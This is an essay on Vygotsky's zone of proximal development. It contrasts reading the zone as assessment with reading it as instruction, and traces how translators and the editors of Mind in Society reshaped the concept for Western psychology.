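# Vygotsky's zone of proximal development as assessment and as instruction

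## The zone of proximal development and two ways of reading it

In developmental psychology, the zone of proximal development is what a child cannot yet do alone but can do with help from an adult or a more capable child. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky (1896–1934) introduced the concept in the last years of his life. Zaretsky (2021), in *One More Time on the Zone of Proximal Development*, counts Vygotsky among the most frequently cited psychologists and the zone among the most widely used ideas in psychological practice.

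People who use the idea disagree about what the zone is. Some see it as a gap that an examiner can measure, because help reveals abilities that are already forming in the child. Others see it as a product of teaching, which creates abilities that would not have formed otherwise. Vygotsky wrote passages that favour each view, and one chapter of his *Thinking and Speech* contains both kinds.

### Mental age

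Vygotsky worked in pedology. *The mental test as a boundary object in early-20th-century Russian child science* (Byford, 2014) describes it as a multidisciplinary field covering the biological, psychological and social sides of child development. In the late 1920s the Soviet state set up a pedology service across its schools, and pedologists used mental tests to sort a fast-growing mass of pupils. A child who did badly could end up in a special school, so what an examiner would accept as an answer mattered a good deal to a pupil of the early 1930s. In 1936, two years after Vygotsky's death, the Communist Party dismantled pedology on the ground that pedologists had labelled far too many children "backward", especially among workers and ethnic minorities. It also banned testing, and the ban lasted until 1991.

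Vygotsky argued about a score called mental age. Test makers tried problems on children of each age and assigned each problem to the age at which most children could solve it (three in four, in the French test of 1908 that introduced the method). An examiner then gave a child problems of rising difficulty. A child who solved the problems for eight-year-olds but failed those for nine-year-olds had a mental age of eight, whatever the child's actual age. IQ was mental age divided by actual age, expressed as a percentage, so an eight-year-old with a mental age of twelve had an IQ of 150, and one with a mental age of six had an IQ of 75.

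The child had to take the test alone. If the examiner asked a leading question or pointed towards the solution, the answer did not count. Vygotsky thought this rule excluded the most useful information in the test.

### Two children with the same score

Vygotsky's fullest example comes from *The Problem of Age*, a chapter of an unfinished book that appeared in English in 1998. Two eight-year-olds, working alone, both solve the problems for their age but no harder ones. An ordinary examiner would stop there and report that they are equal, but Vygotsky's examiner goes on to harder problems and offers help. The examiner may show how to solve a problem and see whether the child can then do it, begin the solution and ask the child to finish, explain the principle and ask leading questions, or let the child work with a more advanced child. With this help, one child solves problems for twelve-year-olds,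 while the other gets only as far as those for nine-year-olds.

Each child now has two scores, one for solo performance (what the child achieves without help) and one for assisted performance (what the same child achieves with it). The zone is the distance between them:

- first child: 12 − 8 = 4 years
- second child: 9 − 8 = 1 year

Vygotsky defined the zone of proximal development as the distance between the level a child reaches alone and the level the child reaches under adult guidance or in cooperation with more intelligent peers. He gave this definition in a lecture that Alex Kozulin translated in 2011 as *The Dynamics of the Schoolchild's Mental Development*.

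The figures vary from text to text. In the lecture the children are ten years old with a mental age of eight, and they too reach twelve and nine, but a few pages later Vygotsky has two eight-year-olds reach ten and nine. *The Problem of Teaching and Mental Development at School Age*, in Stanley Mitchell's 2017 translation, has two children with a mental age of seven who reach nine and seven and a half, so one has a zone of two years and the other a zone of six months. It is safest to treat these numbers as illustrations. *The Problem of Age* introduces its figures with "let us say", although in the lecture Vygotsky speaks of a pair he had studied himself.

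The comparison works only if both children get the same help. If the examiner had walked one child through a complete solution and given the other a single hint, the three-year gap between their assisted scores might reflect only the difference in help. In the lecture, the same educator guides both children.

### Functions and teaching

Vygotsky was interested in what lay behind a child's answers. He assumed that solving a problem draws on psychological functions, meaning mental capacities such as voluntary attention, deliberate memory or reasoning with abstract concepts. In *Thinking and Speech*, he gives the example of a young child who cannot pronounce the sounds "sk" when asked but says "Moscow" without any trouble. The child can make the sounds but lacks deliberate control over them. Similarly, children starting school decline nouns and conjugate verbs correctly without knowing that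 they are doing so. Learning to write requires the control they lack, because a writer has to pick out the separate sounds of a word and address a reader who is not in the room.

A mature function is strong enough for a child to perform alone, while a maturing function is strong enough only for the child to make use of help. Vygotsky compared an examiner who looks only at solo performance to a gardener who judges an orchard by its ripe fruit and ignores the trees that have yet to bear. In the example, the first child's maturing functions are strong enough to handle problems up to the level of age twelve with help, and the second child's only up to the level of age nine. The examiner directly observes only that a child fails alone and then succeeds with help, and Vygotsky infers a maturing function to explain this.

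The other term a reader needs is *obuchenie*, a Russian word with no English equivalent, which Vygotsky used for what goes on between teacher and pupil. Cole (2009), in *The Perils of Translation*, explains that it refers to a two-sided process in which the child's knowledge and mental processes change and an adult organises the surroundings in which this happens. Translators have used "learning", "instruction" and "teaching", and the choice affects what a sentence about the zone appears to claim. If *learning* creates the zone, the child may perhaps be alone, whereas *teaching* requires an adult to take part. Cole, who helped to edit the 1978 volume that used "learning", thinks that many readers missed Vygotsky's concern with deliberate school instruction, and that this is one reason why they have understood the zone so differently. Myra Barrs, who edited Mitchell's translation, prefers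 "teaching" but warns that the word must still include the pupil's part in the activity.

### The assessment reading

On the assessment reading, the zone belongs to the child, and an examiner finds out how large it is. Three claims make up the view:

1. The zone exists before the help is given.
2. The help is a probe. It reveals functions that are already maturing and does not produce them.
3. The result is a fact about the child, given that help.

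*The Problem of Age* fits this view because it defines the zone as "the area of immature, but maturing processes". On this definition, the first child already had a zone of four years before the test, and the examiner's leading questions revealed it but did not create it.

The words "given that help" in the third claim matter because different kinds of help can produce different results. Suppose the first child could solve the problems for ten-year-olds with leading questions alone, and those for twelve-year-olds after a full demonstration. The same child would then have a zone of two years or four, depending on the help. An examiner's report of a four-year zone is therefore incomplete unless it says what the help consisted of. Later psychologists used this principle to develop a group of tests called dynamic assessment, in which the examiner gives help and records how the person responds.

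The first claim also allows for earlier teaching to have shaped the zone. In the lecture, Vygotsky discusses children from homes with books, who arrive at school with high test scores but a small zone because favourable conditions have let them use up much of it early. An assessor can accept that upbringing shaped these children's zones while denying that the help given *during the test* creates them.

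### The instructional reading

On the instructional reading, the order of events is reversed. Its claims are these:

1. Teaching brings the zone about. Until somebody starts to work with the child on a thing the child cannot do, there is no zone for it.
2. The help is a cause. It starts the formation of functions that would not otherwise have formed.
3. A score is at most a by-product of this process.

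The main text here is *The Problem of Teaching and Mental Development at School Age*, in which Vygotsky calls creating the zone the essential characteristic of teaching. He writes that teaching calls up processes that "would not arise at all" without it. His example is a child whose parents neither hear nor speak. The child has every natural disposition for speech but hears none, and so never comes to speak or develops the functions that depend on speaking.

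The illustration rests on Vygotsky's general claim that each higher function appears twice, first as something people do together and only later as something the child does inwardly. For instance, children argue with one another before they can weigh reasons in private. If he was right, when an adult questions a child who is stuck, the question and answer together are the capacity in its early, shared form, not just a prompt to a capacity inside the child.

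Much help falls outside this account. Vygotsky argued that an adult who learns to type gains a skill but relies on functions that finished developing long ago, so the lessons change nothing else in the adult's mind. A child learning to write, by contrast, needs functions that have barely begun to develop when the lessons start. On the instructional reading, the help that matters is therefore closer to a school year than to a hint on a test item, so the score counts for little. A test session with prompts may start some development, but it is a short and rather odd piece of teaching, and its score measures how far one adult and one child got in the time they had.

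### What follows for the two children

Both readings accept the facts of the example, in which two children perform at an eight-year-old's level alone, but with help one reaches a twelve-year-old's level and the other a nine-year-old's. They also agree that looking only at the solo scores misses something.

An assessor will say that the children's maturing functions already differed before the examiner offered the first hint, and that the ordinary test was not sensitive enough to detect the difference. Someone who holds the instructional reading will be more cautious about locating the difference in the children. On this reading, the two assisted scores come from two collaborations, and neither child had a zone of four years or one year before working with the examiner. The teaching that comes next is what will matter for both children.

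Suppose nobody ever teaches either child what the harder problems require. According to the assessment reading, both children still have their zones, and an examiner who came back a week later with the same kinds of help should find roughly twelve and nine again. The longer forecast is less certain. Vygotsky often repeated that what a child does today with help, the child will do tomorrow alone. In the lecture he supported this with a 1930 study by the American researcher McCarthy, which found that children aged five to seven could do independently most of what children aged three to five could do only under guidance. That pattern would give the first child a long lead over the second. But Vygotsky limited his forecast to cases where the conditions of development "stay the same", and withdrawing all teaching changes them. A careful assessor will predict that the first child pulls ahead under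 ordinary schooling, and will say much less about what happens without it.

The more extreme instructional prediction is that without teaching, the new functions do not form in either child. Both remain unable to independently solve problems that depend on those functions, and the first child's apparent three-year lead brings no later advantage. Nobody can test this prediction in its pure form, since every child gets some teaching. Vygotsky insisted that teaching starts long before school, when a child first asks what things are called and an adult answers. Researchers can vary only the amount and kind of teaching children get.

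A teacher who accepts the assessment reading would begin with a test that includes help and plan lessons from the result. The first child can start, with support, on work well beyond an eight-year-old's level, while the second should get work for nine-year-olds and nothing much harder for now. In the lecture, Vygotsky wanted to form whole classes on this principle, so that the work falls within the children's zones. He suggested a class pitched at ten for a child with a mental age of eight.

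A teacher who accepts the instructional reading would choose a subject that needs functions the children do not yet have, such as writing, and start it with them. Vygotsky described special schools of his day that did the opposite. They had learned from research that their pupils were poor at abstract thinking, so they taught them almost entirely through visual aids. This made the weakness worse, because it accustomed the children to visual thinking and stifled what abstract thinking they had. An assessor could fairly reply that the research did not show what the pupils could do with help. The two readings would still lead teachers to disagree about a pupil like the second child, whose assisted score is also low. A teacher who accepts the assessment reading would take the single year as the limit for the present lessons, while one who accepts the instructional reading would see it mainly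 as a sign of how little anyone has yet done with the child.

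## What Vygotsky wrote about the zone in 1933 and 1934

All of Vygotsky's surviving remarks about the zone come from roughly the last fifteen months of his life. Valsiner and van der Veer (1993), in *The Encoding of Distance*, traced the term through his lectures and manuscripts, and the earliest use they could document was in a Moscow lecture of 17 March 1933. He may have used it a little before that. Much of his work from these years survives only as notes and shorthand records, often in poor condition. The psychologist Seth Chaiklin counts at least eight published texts that mention the zone, most of them only in a brief remark. These matter most:

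| Date | Text | Published in Russian |
|---|---|---|
| 17 March 1933 | Moscow lecture on how pedologists should analyse teaching | 1935 |
| 23 March 1933 | Leningrad lecture, the basis of *The Problem of Age* | 1984 |
| 20 May 1933 | Leningrad lecture on everyday and scientific concepts | 1935 |
| 1933 | Leningrad lecture on play | 1966 |
| December 1933 | *The Dynamics of the Schoolchild's Mental Development*, a lecture | 1935 |
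| 1933 or 1934 | *The Problem of Teaching and Mental Development at School Age*, an essay | 1935 |
| 1934 | *Thinking and Speech*, chapter 6 | 1934 |

The 1935 pieces come from a posthumous collection, *Umstvennoye razvitiye detey v protsesse obucheniya* ("Mental Development of Children in the Process of Teaching"), which contains both articles and shorthand records of talks. Vygotsky did not live to revise these records, so much of the later argument about the zone relies on sentences that a stenographer took down.

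Some online copies of the essay misdate it by putting "1931" in their web address. Vygotsky already had most of the ideas by that year. In a 1931 manuscript he argued that upbringing should aim at functions that are still forming, and he criticised intelligence tests for measuring only finished ones. He compared the testers to a doctor who diagnoses influenza because the thermometer shows a fever. According to Valsiner and van der Veer, he did not yet have one concept that tied these ideas together.

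The Moscow laboratory where Vygotsky's group ran its experiments closed under political pressure that year, and the group scattered. He began lecturing in Leningrad and put much of his effort into pedology, so he developed the idea of the zone largely while speaking to people who tested or taught children.

### Passages for the assessment reading

Vygotsky gave the lecture of 17 March at an institute of defectology, the Soviet name for the study of children with disabilities. He complained that school pedologists typically sat through a lesson with pencil and paper, then commented on how interested and attentive the children had been. He wanted them to establish two levels of development in each child. The level of actual development was what had already matured. The zone was what he described as processes that are not yet mature but are already on their way and will bear fruit tomorrow.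 This wording implies that the processes are under way before the pedologist assesses the child. Vygotsky credited the German psychologist Ernst Meumann in the same passage.

Six days later, in Leningrad, he gave the lecture that he probably wrote up as *The Problem of Age* in late 1933 or early 1934. In that text, Vygotsky explains that he wants two levels because different functions mature at different times, so at any moment some of a child's functions are complete and others are only forming. He includes identifying both in "normative age-level diagnostics", in which the psychologist compares a child with the standards for each age.

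He also explains why an IQ score is not enough. A psychologist who reports a low IQ when parents bring in a slow and forgetful child is like a bad doctor who diagnoses a cough when a patient complains of one. Neither diagnosis explains anything or helps anyone decide what to do next. The zone was meant to provide an explanation and a forecast, so it had to be something a psychologist could find in the child.

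The best textual support for the assessment reading may be a passage in Chapter 6 of *Thinking and Speech* about teaching at the wrong level. A capable child in a weak class gets work that is too easy, and a weak child in a capable class gets work that is too hard. Vygotsky writes that in both cases the teaching takes place outside the zone and the child's development suffers. The passage supports the assessment reading because teaching can fall outside the zone only if the zone has limits that do not depend on that teaching.

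Vygotsky believed that these limits shift with age. In *The Problem of Age* he points out that a child who starts learning to speak at three has more difficulty than one who starts at eighteen months, although the older child has better attention and motor control. He concluded that teaching relies on functions that are still maturing, because if it relied on mature ones, a later start should make learning easier. He also concluded that every subject can be started too late as well as too early.

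### Three theories he rejected

In the essay on teaching and mental development, Vygotsky first defines the zone as the gap between what a child can do with guidance and what the child can do alone. A few pages later, he writes that teaching creates the zone. The theories he was arguing against help explain how he got from one statement to the other.

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget studied children's thinking apart from anything they had learned at school. He would ask a five-year-old why the sun does not fall down. No five-year-old has a ready answer, so Piaget could treat the reply as the child's own thinking. Vygotsky objected that this method rules out any influence of teaching before the research begins. He found the same assumption among Soviet psychologists who checked whether a child's memory and attention were mature enough for arithmetic. They assumed that development had to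 finish before teaching could start, so they never asked whether arithmetic lessons might themselves develop memory and attention.

The American psychologist William James took the opposite view, as did the Soviet reflexologists, who explained behaviour as a set of conditioned reflexes. For them learning *is* development, since both consist in forming habits. Vygotsky said that this theory treats the two processes like identical geometrical figures laid one on top of the other. He grouped Edward Thorndike with them. Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had trained adults to judge the length of short lines and found that the adults still could not judge long ones. Thorndike concluded from such results that the mind is a large collection of separate abilities, each needing its own training. Vygotsky objected that a theory of habits provides no way to distinguish teaching a child to write from teaching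 an adult to ride a bicycle.

Kurt Koffka, one of the founders of Gestalt psychology, combined the two views. He held that development has two parts, learning and the growth of the nervous system, and that each influences the other. He also thought that a child who learns one operation grasps a structure that applies to many others, so one step in learning can bring two steps in development. Vygotsky thought Koffka had said far too little about how growth and learning affect each other. He also thought the theory revived "formal discipline", the old belief that studying a subject such as Latin trains the mind in general.

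Even so, Vygotsky kept a good part of Koffka's view. In *Thinking and Speech* he reported that school subjects share a common basis, because grammar, writing and arithmetic all require children to become aware of what they are doing and to control it. Children who became aware of grammatical cases, for instance, could use what they had learned far outside grammar. He argued that Thorndike got negative results because he tested an elementary skill, judging lines, while school subjects draw on higher functions. This reply is reasonable but hard to check, because Vygotsky says in the book's preface that he does not review in detail the data behind his hypothesis about teaching and development.

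Vygotsky himself held that teaching and development are separate processes and that teaching goes first. He thought that when a child has just learned to add, or has just understood the word "revolution", the child's development in that respect is only beginning, because the new knowledge will set off changes in the child's thinking that no lesson directly taught. On the traditional view, that development is already more or less complete. Vygotsky said something similar on 20 May 1933 about "scientific" concepts, meaning those that schools teach as parts of a system. In his account, these build on the everyday concepts that children pick up for themselves, but also run ahead of the everyday concepts and reorganise them from above.

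### From two people to one

After defining the zone, and before claiming that teaching creates it, Vygotsky states the law that higher functions appear first between people and then within the child. His model case is speech, which begins as a way of communicating with others and only later becomes inner speech, which the child uses to think. He says that the will develops in the same way. Children first learn to submit to a rule with others, and later use rules to govern their own behaviour. Some of his evidence comes from Piaget, who had found that children's moral judgement grows out of cooperation.

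The argument can be set out in steps:

1. A higher function exists first as something people do together.
2. Teaching is something people do together.
3. So teaching can give a function its first, shared form, before the child has it alone.
4. Functions that exist in this shared form, and not yet within the child, make up the zone.
5. So teaching creates the zone.

Vygotsky does not number the steps, and he leaves the fourth mostly to the reader. The third is the weakest. He says he believes the law applies in full to teaching but offers no separate evidence, and learning to speak at home is very different from learning long division in a class of forty. His example of the child who never hears speech shows at most that other people are necessary for a function to form, not that a good teacher can produce any function at any age. He plainly did not think a teacher could, given what he wrote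 about starting too early or too late.

He also wrote that only teaching "organized on the right basis" brings new processes to life. In his view, typing lessons do not do this, but learning to write changes a child as deeply as learning to speak did.

In *Thinking and Speech*, Vygotsky argues that writing lessons bring out the functions that writing needs. He is answering the objection that first-year pupils lack these functions and schools should wait until they begin to mature, which he notes schools do not do. He also cites the Italian educator Maria Montessori, who found that children taught to write at four and a half or five showed an enthusiasm for it that later starters did not. She attributed this to a sensitive period of the kind biologists had found in lower animals. Vygotsky accepts her observations but explains them by collaboration and teaching.

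This evidence doesn't settle whether the lessons cause the functions to develop. Children also get a year older during a year of learning to write, and Vygotsky doesn't compare them with similar children who weren't learning to write. Montessori's observation, if anything, fits the assessment reading better, because it suggests that something in the child had reached the right stage before the teaching began.

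### Play

Vygotsky's lecture on play is harder to reconcile with a reading of the zone as either assessment or instruction, because it describes neither a test nor a lesson. He gave it at the Herzen Pedagogical Institute in Leningrad in 1933, and was speaking about children between three and six. Nikolai Veresov and Myra Barrs published a new translation, *Play and its role in the mental development of the child*, in 2016.

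Vygotsky starts with the child's wishes. A toddler who wants something wants it immediately, and either gets it or is soon distracted. From about three, children also have lasting wishes that nobody can satisfy, such as being a mother or riding a horse. They deal with these by playing. A child who wants to ride treats a stick as a horse.

Vygotsky argues that an imaginary situation always brings rules with it. A girl who plays mother has to do what mothers do. He mentions two sisters who made a game of being "sisters", which they already were. In ordinary life, he says, a preschooler can't consistently follow a rule that goes against an immediate desire, especially a desire for sweets, but in play the same child can. He therefore says that play "creates the zone of proximal development", and that in play it is as though the child were a head taller.

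In Vygotsky's account of play, no adult asks leading questions and no abler child demonstrates anything, though the definition he gave elsewhere includes both. He also compares what children do in play with what they do the rest of the time, rather than comparing solo with assisted performance. Valsiner and van der Veer think the mismatch is minor. In their view, he was describing the preschool child's counterpart of teaching, and children who follow the rules of a game give themselves the kind of support that a tutor would otherwise provide. Adults may also influence play without taking part in it. Vygotsky describes a girl who pushes a spoon into her doll's mouth as soon as the doctor who examined her throat has left. Nobody is helping her, but she copied the whole procedure from an adult.

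The passage mainly fits the instructional reading, since Vygotsky calls play a source of development and compares its role with that of teaching. But he also says that play contains all the tendencies of development in condensed form, as in the focus of a magnifying glass. A magnifying glass concentrates light that is already there, so an assessor could use the same image to describe a test with hints.

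### Three lines of use

Valsiner and van der Veer sort Vygotsky's uses of the term into three groups. In some passages, the zone is a difference score, the assisted level minus the solo level. In others, it is a general contrast between what children can do with other people and what they can do alone, not a calculated score. In the play lecture, Vygotsky extends the term beyond the immediate social situation to a world of objects and imagined roles.

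The sorting works better for passages than for whole texts. For example, it places both chapter 6 of *Thinking and Speech* and the essay on teaching under the general contrast, although each contains a pair of children whose zones Vygotsky measures in years or months. It also separates the uses by situation (a test, a school, a game) rather than by whether the zone exists before the child gets help, so its categories do not separate the two readings.

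Their larger claim is that the concept was descriptive, and that Vygotsky used it mostly as rhetoric against other pedologists. It described something those pedologists were neglecting, but it did not explain how development works. Vygotsky looked to imitation for an explanation, using the word broadly to include everything a child does with help and understanding. They add that later psychologists turned the descriptive term into a causal one.

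Vygotsky used causal language when he wrote that teaching and play *create* the zone, but in those sentences the zone is the effect. To say that a pupil learned quickly because she had a wide zone is a different claim, because it makes the zone the cause. On this point Valsiner and van der Veer seem to be right about the essay and the play lecture. *Thinking and Speech* is less clear, because Vygotsky writes there that the zone "determines" what it is possible to teach a child.

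The charge of rhetoric is also at least partly fair. One of Vygotsky's targets was the "complex system", a Soviet way of organising lessons around broad themes instead of separate subjects. Pedologists had defended it by arguing that it suited the way young children think. Vygotsky agreed, but said this was the problem, because the system trained children in a preschool form of thinking that they ought to be leaving behind. The zone gave him a short way to make this point without needing to measure anyone's zone, and he reports no such measurements in that argument.

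### One concept or two?

Vygotsky is unlikely to have changed his mind, because both ideas appear in the first documented use of the zone, his lecture of 17 March 1933. The lecture describes processes that are already on their way, and Valsiner and van der Veer cite its last page, as well as the essay, for the statement that teaching creates the zone. Both ideas also appear in a single chapter from 1934, where Vygotsky wrote about orchards and about teaching that calls functions to life.

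A difference in audience explains rather more. Vygotsky needed a second number to put beside mental age when he argued with people who relied on it, and he needed teaching to be a cause of development when he argued with Piaget. But he often argued with both in the same text, so the texts do not divide neatly into some for testers and others for teachers. Knowing whom he had in mind also does not make his statements consistent. If teaching essentially creates the zone, it is hard to see how a lesson could be too difficult to fall within it. His qualification about teaching on the right basis helps, but a teacher then needs to know beforehand what the right basis is for a particular child, and Vygotsky's answer is to look at the functions already maturing.

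The best evidence that Vygotsky had one process in mind is a passage in *The Problem of Age*, just after the example of the two eight-year-olds. He writes that cooperation with other people is the nearest source of a child's development, so a psychologist who tests children in cooperation can directly study what drives their maturation. *Thinking and Speech* has a similar sentence, in which teaching "wakens" functions that are already maturing in the zone. These passages suggest that earlier teaching and family life start a function developing, the child's performance with help on a test shows how far it has developed, and further teaching develops it more and starts others. On this account, the zone exists before any particular lesson but not before all teaching. This reconstruction is plausible, but Vygotsky never set it out himself.

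Valsiner and van der Veer raise a difficulty with Vygotsky's forecast that a child will do alone tomorrow what the child does with help today. The forecast assumes that the same function simply passes from the child and helper together to the child alone. But earlier in *The Problem of Age*, Vygotsky criticises the American psychologist Arnold Gesell for treating development as the growth of what is there from the start, and insists that development produces things that did not exist before. If something new forms on the way, a test with help cannot show what it will be. Vygotsky does not deal with this. In *The Problem of Age* he twice promises a fuller treatment of teaching and development in the closing chapters of the book, but he died before he could finish it.

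## How translators and editors brought the zone to Western psychology

When the Communist Party dismantled pedology in 1936, Vygotsky's work lost the readers he had written it for. Valsiner and van der Veer write that his prominence in pedology became a pretext for blacklisting him. Even in 1956, when Soviet psychologists were reintroducing his work, one of them felt obliged to explain his pedology away as an occasional error.

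The idea of testing children with help reached the West largely through Alexander Luria, Vygotsky's student and collaborator. It did so despite the ban, which outlawed mental tests but left schools teaching as before, and so should have hurt the zone's use in assessment more than its use in instruction.

### Luria and the first translations

Valsiner and van der Veer credit Luria as a mediator in the diagnostic use of the zone, and refer to a 1980 article by Robert Wozniak on Soviet psychology and education. By 1961, Luria had argued in an English-language article for American clinicians that a child's unaided performance gives an incomplete picture, and that an examiner should also find out how the child performs with help and how much the child gains from it.

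This is the assessment reading, but Luria had also written about instruction. In 1931 he said that an educator need not wait for a child's nervous system to mature and could reorganise its processes from "above". A year earlier, another member of the group, Alexander Zaporozhets, had criticised IQ tests for failing to account for a child's further intellectual development. Yasnitsky, in *Lev Vygotsky*, argues that historians should treat Vygotsky as the leading figure in a network of scholars with a shared research agenda rather than as a solitary genius. The remarks of 1930 and 1931 fit that view. Members of the group had expressed both ideas before Vygotsky named the zone, so Luria did not distort the concept by passing on its diagnostic half.

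*Thought and Language* (1962), an abridged translation of *Thinking and Speech*, was the first book to bring the term to English readers. It kept both the example of two eight-year-olds who, with help, reach the levels of twelve- and nine-year-olds, and the argument that teaching should run ahead of development. Readers could therefore have understood the zone as a matter of either assessment or instruction. Few seem to have taken much notice of it, and it did not attract sustained attention in English until 1978.

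A year later Joan Simon translated the essay on teaching and mental development for *Educational Psychology in the U.S.S.R.*, a collection she edited with Brian Simon. The essay is the main text for the instructional reading, but two of Simon's word choices favored the assessment reading. She called the concept the "zone of potential development", though the Russian adjective means "nearest". "Potential" suggests something a child already has rather than the development that comes next. She also used "learning" for *obuchenie* in the title, fifteen years before the more famous translation did.

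### The making of *Mind in Society*

The book that made the zone famous began as a favour to Luria. Michael Cole had been a postdoctoral fellow in Moscow, and in the early 1970s Luria gave him rough translations of two works by Vygotsky, neither of which was the essay on teaching. *Comments on prior Comments* (Cole, 2012) reprints his account of what followed. He could not persuade the publisher that the manuscripts were worth printing, because they seemed dated and their polemics were hard to follow. So Cole, Vera John-Steiner, Sylvia Scribner and Ellen Souberman selected parts of the two works and added several essays "of an applied nature" to show how the theory worked in practice. The chapter on the zone was among these additions.

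*Mind in Society* appeared in 1978 with Vygotsky named as its author. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin reviewed it in the *New York Review of Books* under the title "The Mozart of Psychology". Cole had expected the book to fail, but interest in it boomed. Yasnitsky points out that Vygotsky never wrote such a book. The editors compiled it from fragments from different periods of his career, and they admitted in the preface that by "tampering with the original" they might have distorted history.

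The editors tampered with some chapters more than others. They said they "constructed" the first four from a single manuscript, "Tool and Symbol". Those chapters are hard to check against the Russian because when Luria later looked for the Russian text for the Soviet collected works, he could find only an English one. He had the neuropsychologist Elkhonon Goldberg translate it back into Russian.

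Chapter 6, "Interaction between Learning and Development", is easier to check. The preface correctly traces it to the 1935 collection of Vygotsky's articles and talks, but does not show that the chapter draws on two separate pieces in the collection. These are the essay that Simon had translated and the December 1933 lecture on the schoolchild's mental development.

### Where the famous definition comes from

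Most people who quote Vygotsky on the zone quote page 86 of *Mind in Society* (1978), which defines it as the distance between what a child can do alone and what the child can do with adults or "more capable peers". Two later translations let readers trace that sentence. Alex Kozulin translated the lecture in 2011. Stanley Mitchell translated the essay in 2010 and died the next year, and Myra Barrs published his version in 2017. According to Barrs's notes, Mitchell did not know the 1978 translation, so the differences in his version were not attempts to correct it.

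| | Lecture (Kozulin) | Essay (Mitchell) | Chapter 6 (1978) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two children | aged ten, mental age eight | mental age seven | aged ten, mental age eight |
| Levels reached with help | twelve and nine | nine and seven and a half | twelve and nine |
| Helpers named in the definition | adults or "more intelligent peers" | adults | adults or "more capable peers" |
| "Buds" and "flowers" of development | present | absent | present |
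| McCarthy's study | present | absent | present |

In every row, chapter 6 agrees with the lecture and differs from the essay. Chapter 6 and the lecture also share two small oddities that the essay lacks. Vygotsky remarks that for ten years not even the most profound scholars had considered that what children do with help might reveal more than what they do alone, and he then explains that one child might miss half a year of school through illness. So the editors, or a translator working for them, inserted a continuous stretch of argument from the lecture into the middle of the essay.

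They borrowed from the lecture elsewhere too. A passage near the start of chapter 6 says that Alfred Binet, who devised the first mental-age tests, and others like him feared teaching a subject too early. The lecture has counterparts to this passage and to the chapter's later example of a teacher solving an arithmetic problem on the blackboard.

Chapter 6 is nevertheless nearly 2,000 words shorter than Mitchell's version of the essay. The missing passages include the child whose parents neither hear nor speak, the comparison between an adult who learns to type and a child who learns to write, and the criticism of the Soviet "complex system". The chapter also omits a sentence near the end in which Vygotsky says that tests of achievement never reflect the real course of a child's development. It replaces "revolution", his example of a word that a child has just understood, with "a word".

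Pedology has disappeared as well. In Vygotsky's lecture the zone helps "the pedologist and the educator", while in chapter 6 it provides a tool for "psychologists and educators". Few Western readers in 1978 would have known what a pedologist was, so the change made the chapter easier to read. But it also hid that Vygotsky had been addressing people who tested children for a living.

### What the insertion did to the argument

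In the essay, Vygotsky introduces his example of two children and then turns to imitation. He says psychologists had judged a child's level only by independent activity and had left out imitation. He replies that an animal can imitate only what it could also do by itself, whereas a child can go further, within limits, and do so with understanding. After explaining why help can take a child further than working alone, he defines the zone as the difference between what a child can do under adult guidance and what the child can do alone.

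Chapter 6 defines the zone before it discusses imitation. The definition follows directly from the scores of twelve and nine, and it describes a procedure, since each of the two levels is "determined" by a kind of problem solving. The metaphor of buds and flowers and McCarthy's forecast come next. The chapter then presents imitation as something psychologists must reconsider once they fully understand the zone, so what had explained the zone now appears as a consequence of it. A reader who stops at page 86, as many evidently do, learns how to calculate a score but not why it should mean anything.

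The insertion also moved assisted performance further from the claim that teaching creates the zone, two ideas Vygotsky was trying to join in the essay. The essay moves fairly quickly from the first to the second, which it supports with the child who never hears speech and the contrast between typing and writing. In chapter 6, the claim comes after several pages on functions that are already maturing, and both examples are missing. The claim that learning creates the zone therefore comes just after a description of the zone as a set of buds. This tension was already present in the essay, where Vygotsky also measures the zones of a pair of children. The editors strengthened the idea of a zone that can be measured and removed some of the best support for the idea that teaching creates it.

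In the lecture, Vygotsky defined the zone while trying to explain a puzzle about IQ. Children who entered school with high scores tended to lose ground relative to their own starting point, while children with low scores tended to gain. He introduced the zone as one factor that might account for this. Chapter 6 includes the definition but not the puzzle, so its readers could not see what Vygotsky had wanted the measurement to explain.

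Teachers who justify group work by citing Vygotsky usually rely on the phrase "more capable peers", which does not come from the essay whose argument the chapter otherwise follows. The idea is still Vygotsky's. He mentions "more intelligent" peers in the lecture, and in *The Problem of Age* he lists work with a more advanced child among the kinds of help an examiner may give. The essay also leaves room for learning from people other than adults, since it refers to imitation "in a collective sphere". The change from "more intelligent" to "more capable" may matter more than the source of the phrase. In a lecture about mental age, a more intelligent peer is presumably one with a higher score, whereas a more capable peer could be any classmate who knows how to do the task.

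### "Learning" for *obuchenie*

The other long-running complaint about chapter 6 is that the 1978 text says *learning* creates the zone, whereas Mitchell has Vygotsky say that *teaching* does. Cole did not translate the chapter, but he was the only one of the four editors who read Russian, and he accepts responsibility for the misunderstandings.

He worried about what "learning" meant to American psychologists. Their textbooks defined it as a relatively permanent change in behaviour brought about by experience, with or without a teacher. The tradition of James and Thorndike, which the essay rejects, equated learning with development. A reader who brought this meaning to chapter 6 could conclude that any experience creates a zone, or could fail to see why Vygotsky distinguished learning from development.

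As early as 1980, Andrew Sutton, who wrote about Soviet special education, objected that the usual translation made much Russian work "wholly meaningless" in English. He added that in Russian psychology "develop" can take an object, so children develop and adults also develop them. Cole and his colleagues tried writing "teaching/learning" instead, but hardly anyone followed them, and they could not get a note added to later printings of the book. In 2020 Cole called the usual translation a mistranslation and said he preferred Kozulin's version. When Mitchell's essay went online the following year, Cole (2021) welcomed it and said he now uses "instruction".

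The case against translating *obuchenie* as "learning" is good but not overwhelming. By Cole's own account, Vygotsky's colleagues often used *obuchenie* to translate the English word "learning", so the choice was not simply an American mistake. Mitchell is not consistent either. His version opens with the question of how *learning* relates to development, and in a summary near the end, development follows "learning processes" and so creates zones. The claim in that summary is much the same as in chapter 6.

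A better word would also have solved only part of the problem, because the definition on page 86 does not contain the disputed one.

### Testers and teachers after 1978

In 1979 Ann Brown and Lucia French published an article on what the zone implied for intelligence testing in the year 2000. They called it the zone of *potential* development, using Simon's phrase, although *Mind in Society* had used "proximal" the year before. This suggests that their idea of the zone drew partly on earlier sources. Brown's group later tested children with graded hints, and this became the best-known experimental work on the zone as assessment. Valsiner and van der Veer complain that such work treats learning as a property of the child and turns the zone into a measure of individual differences. They concede that Vygotsky had invited this by explaining the zone in the language of tests.

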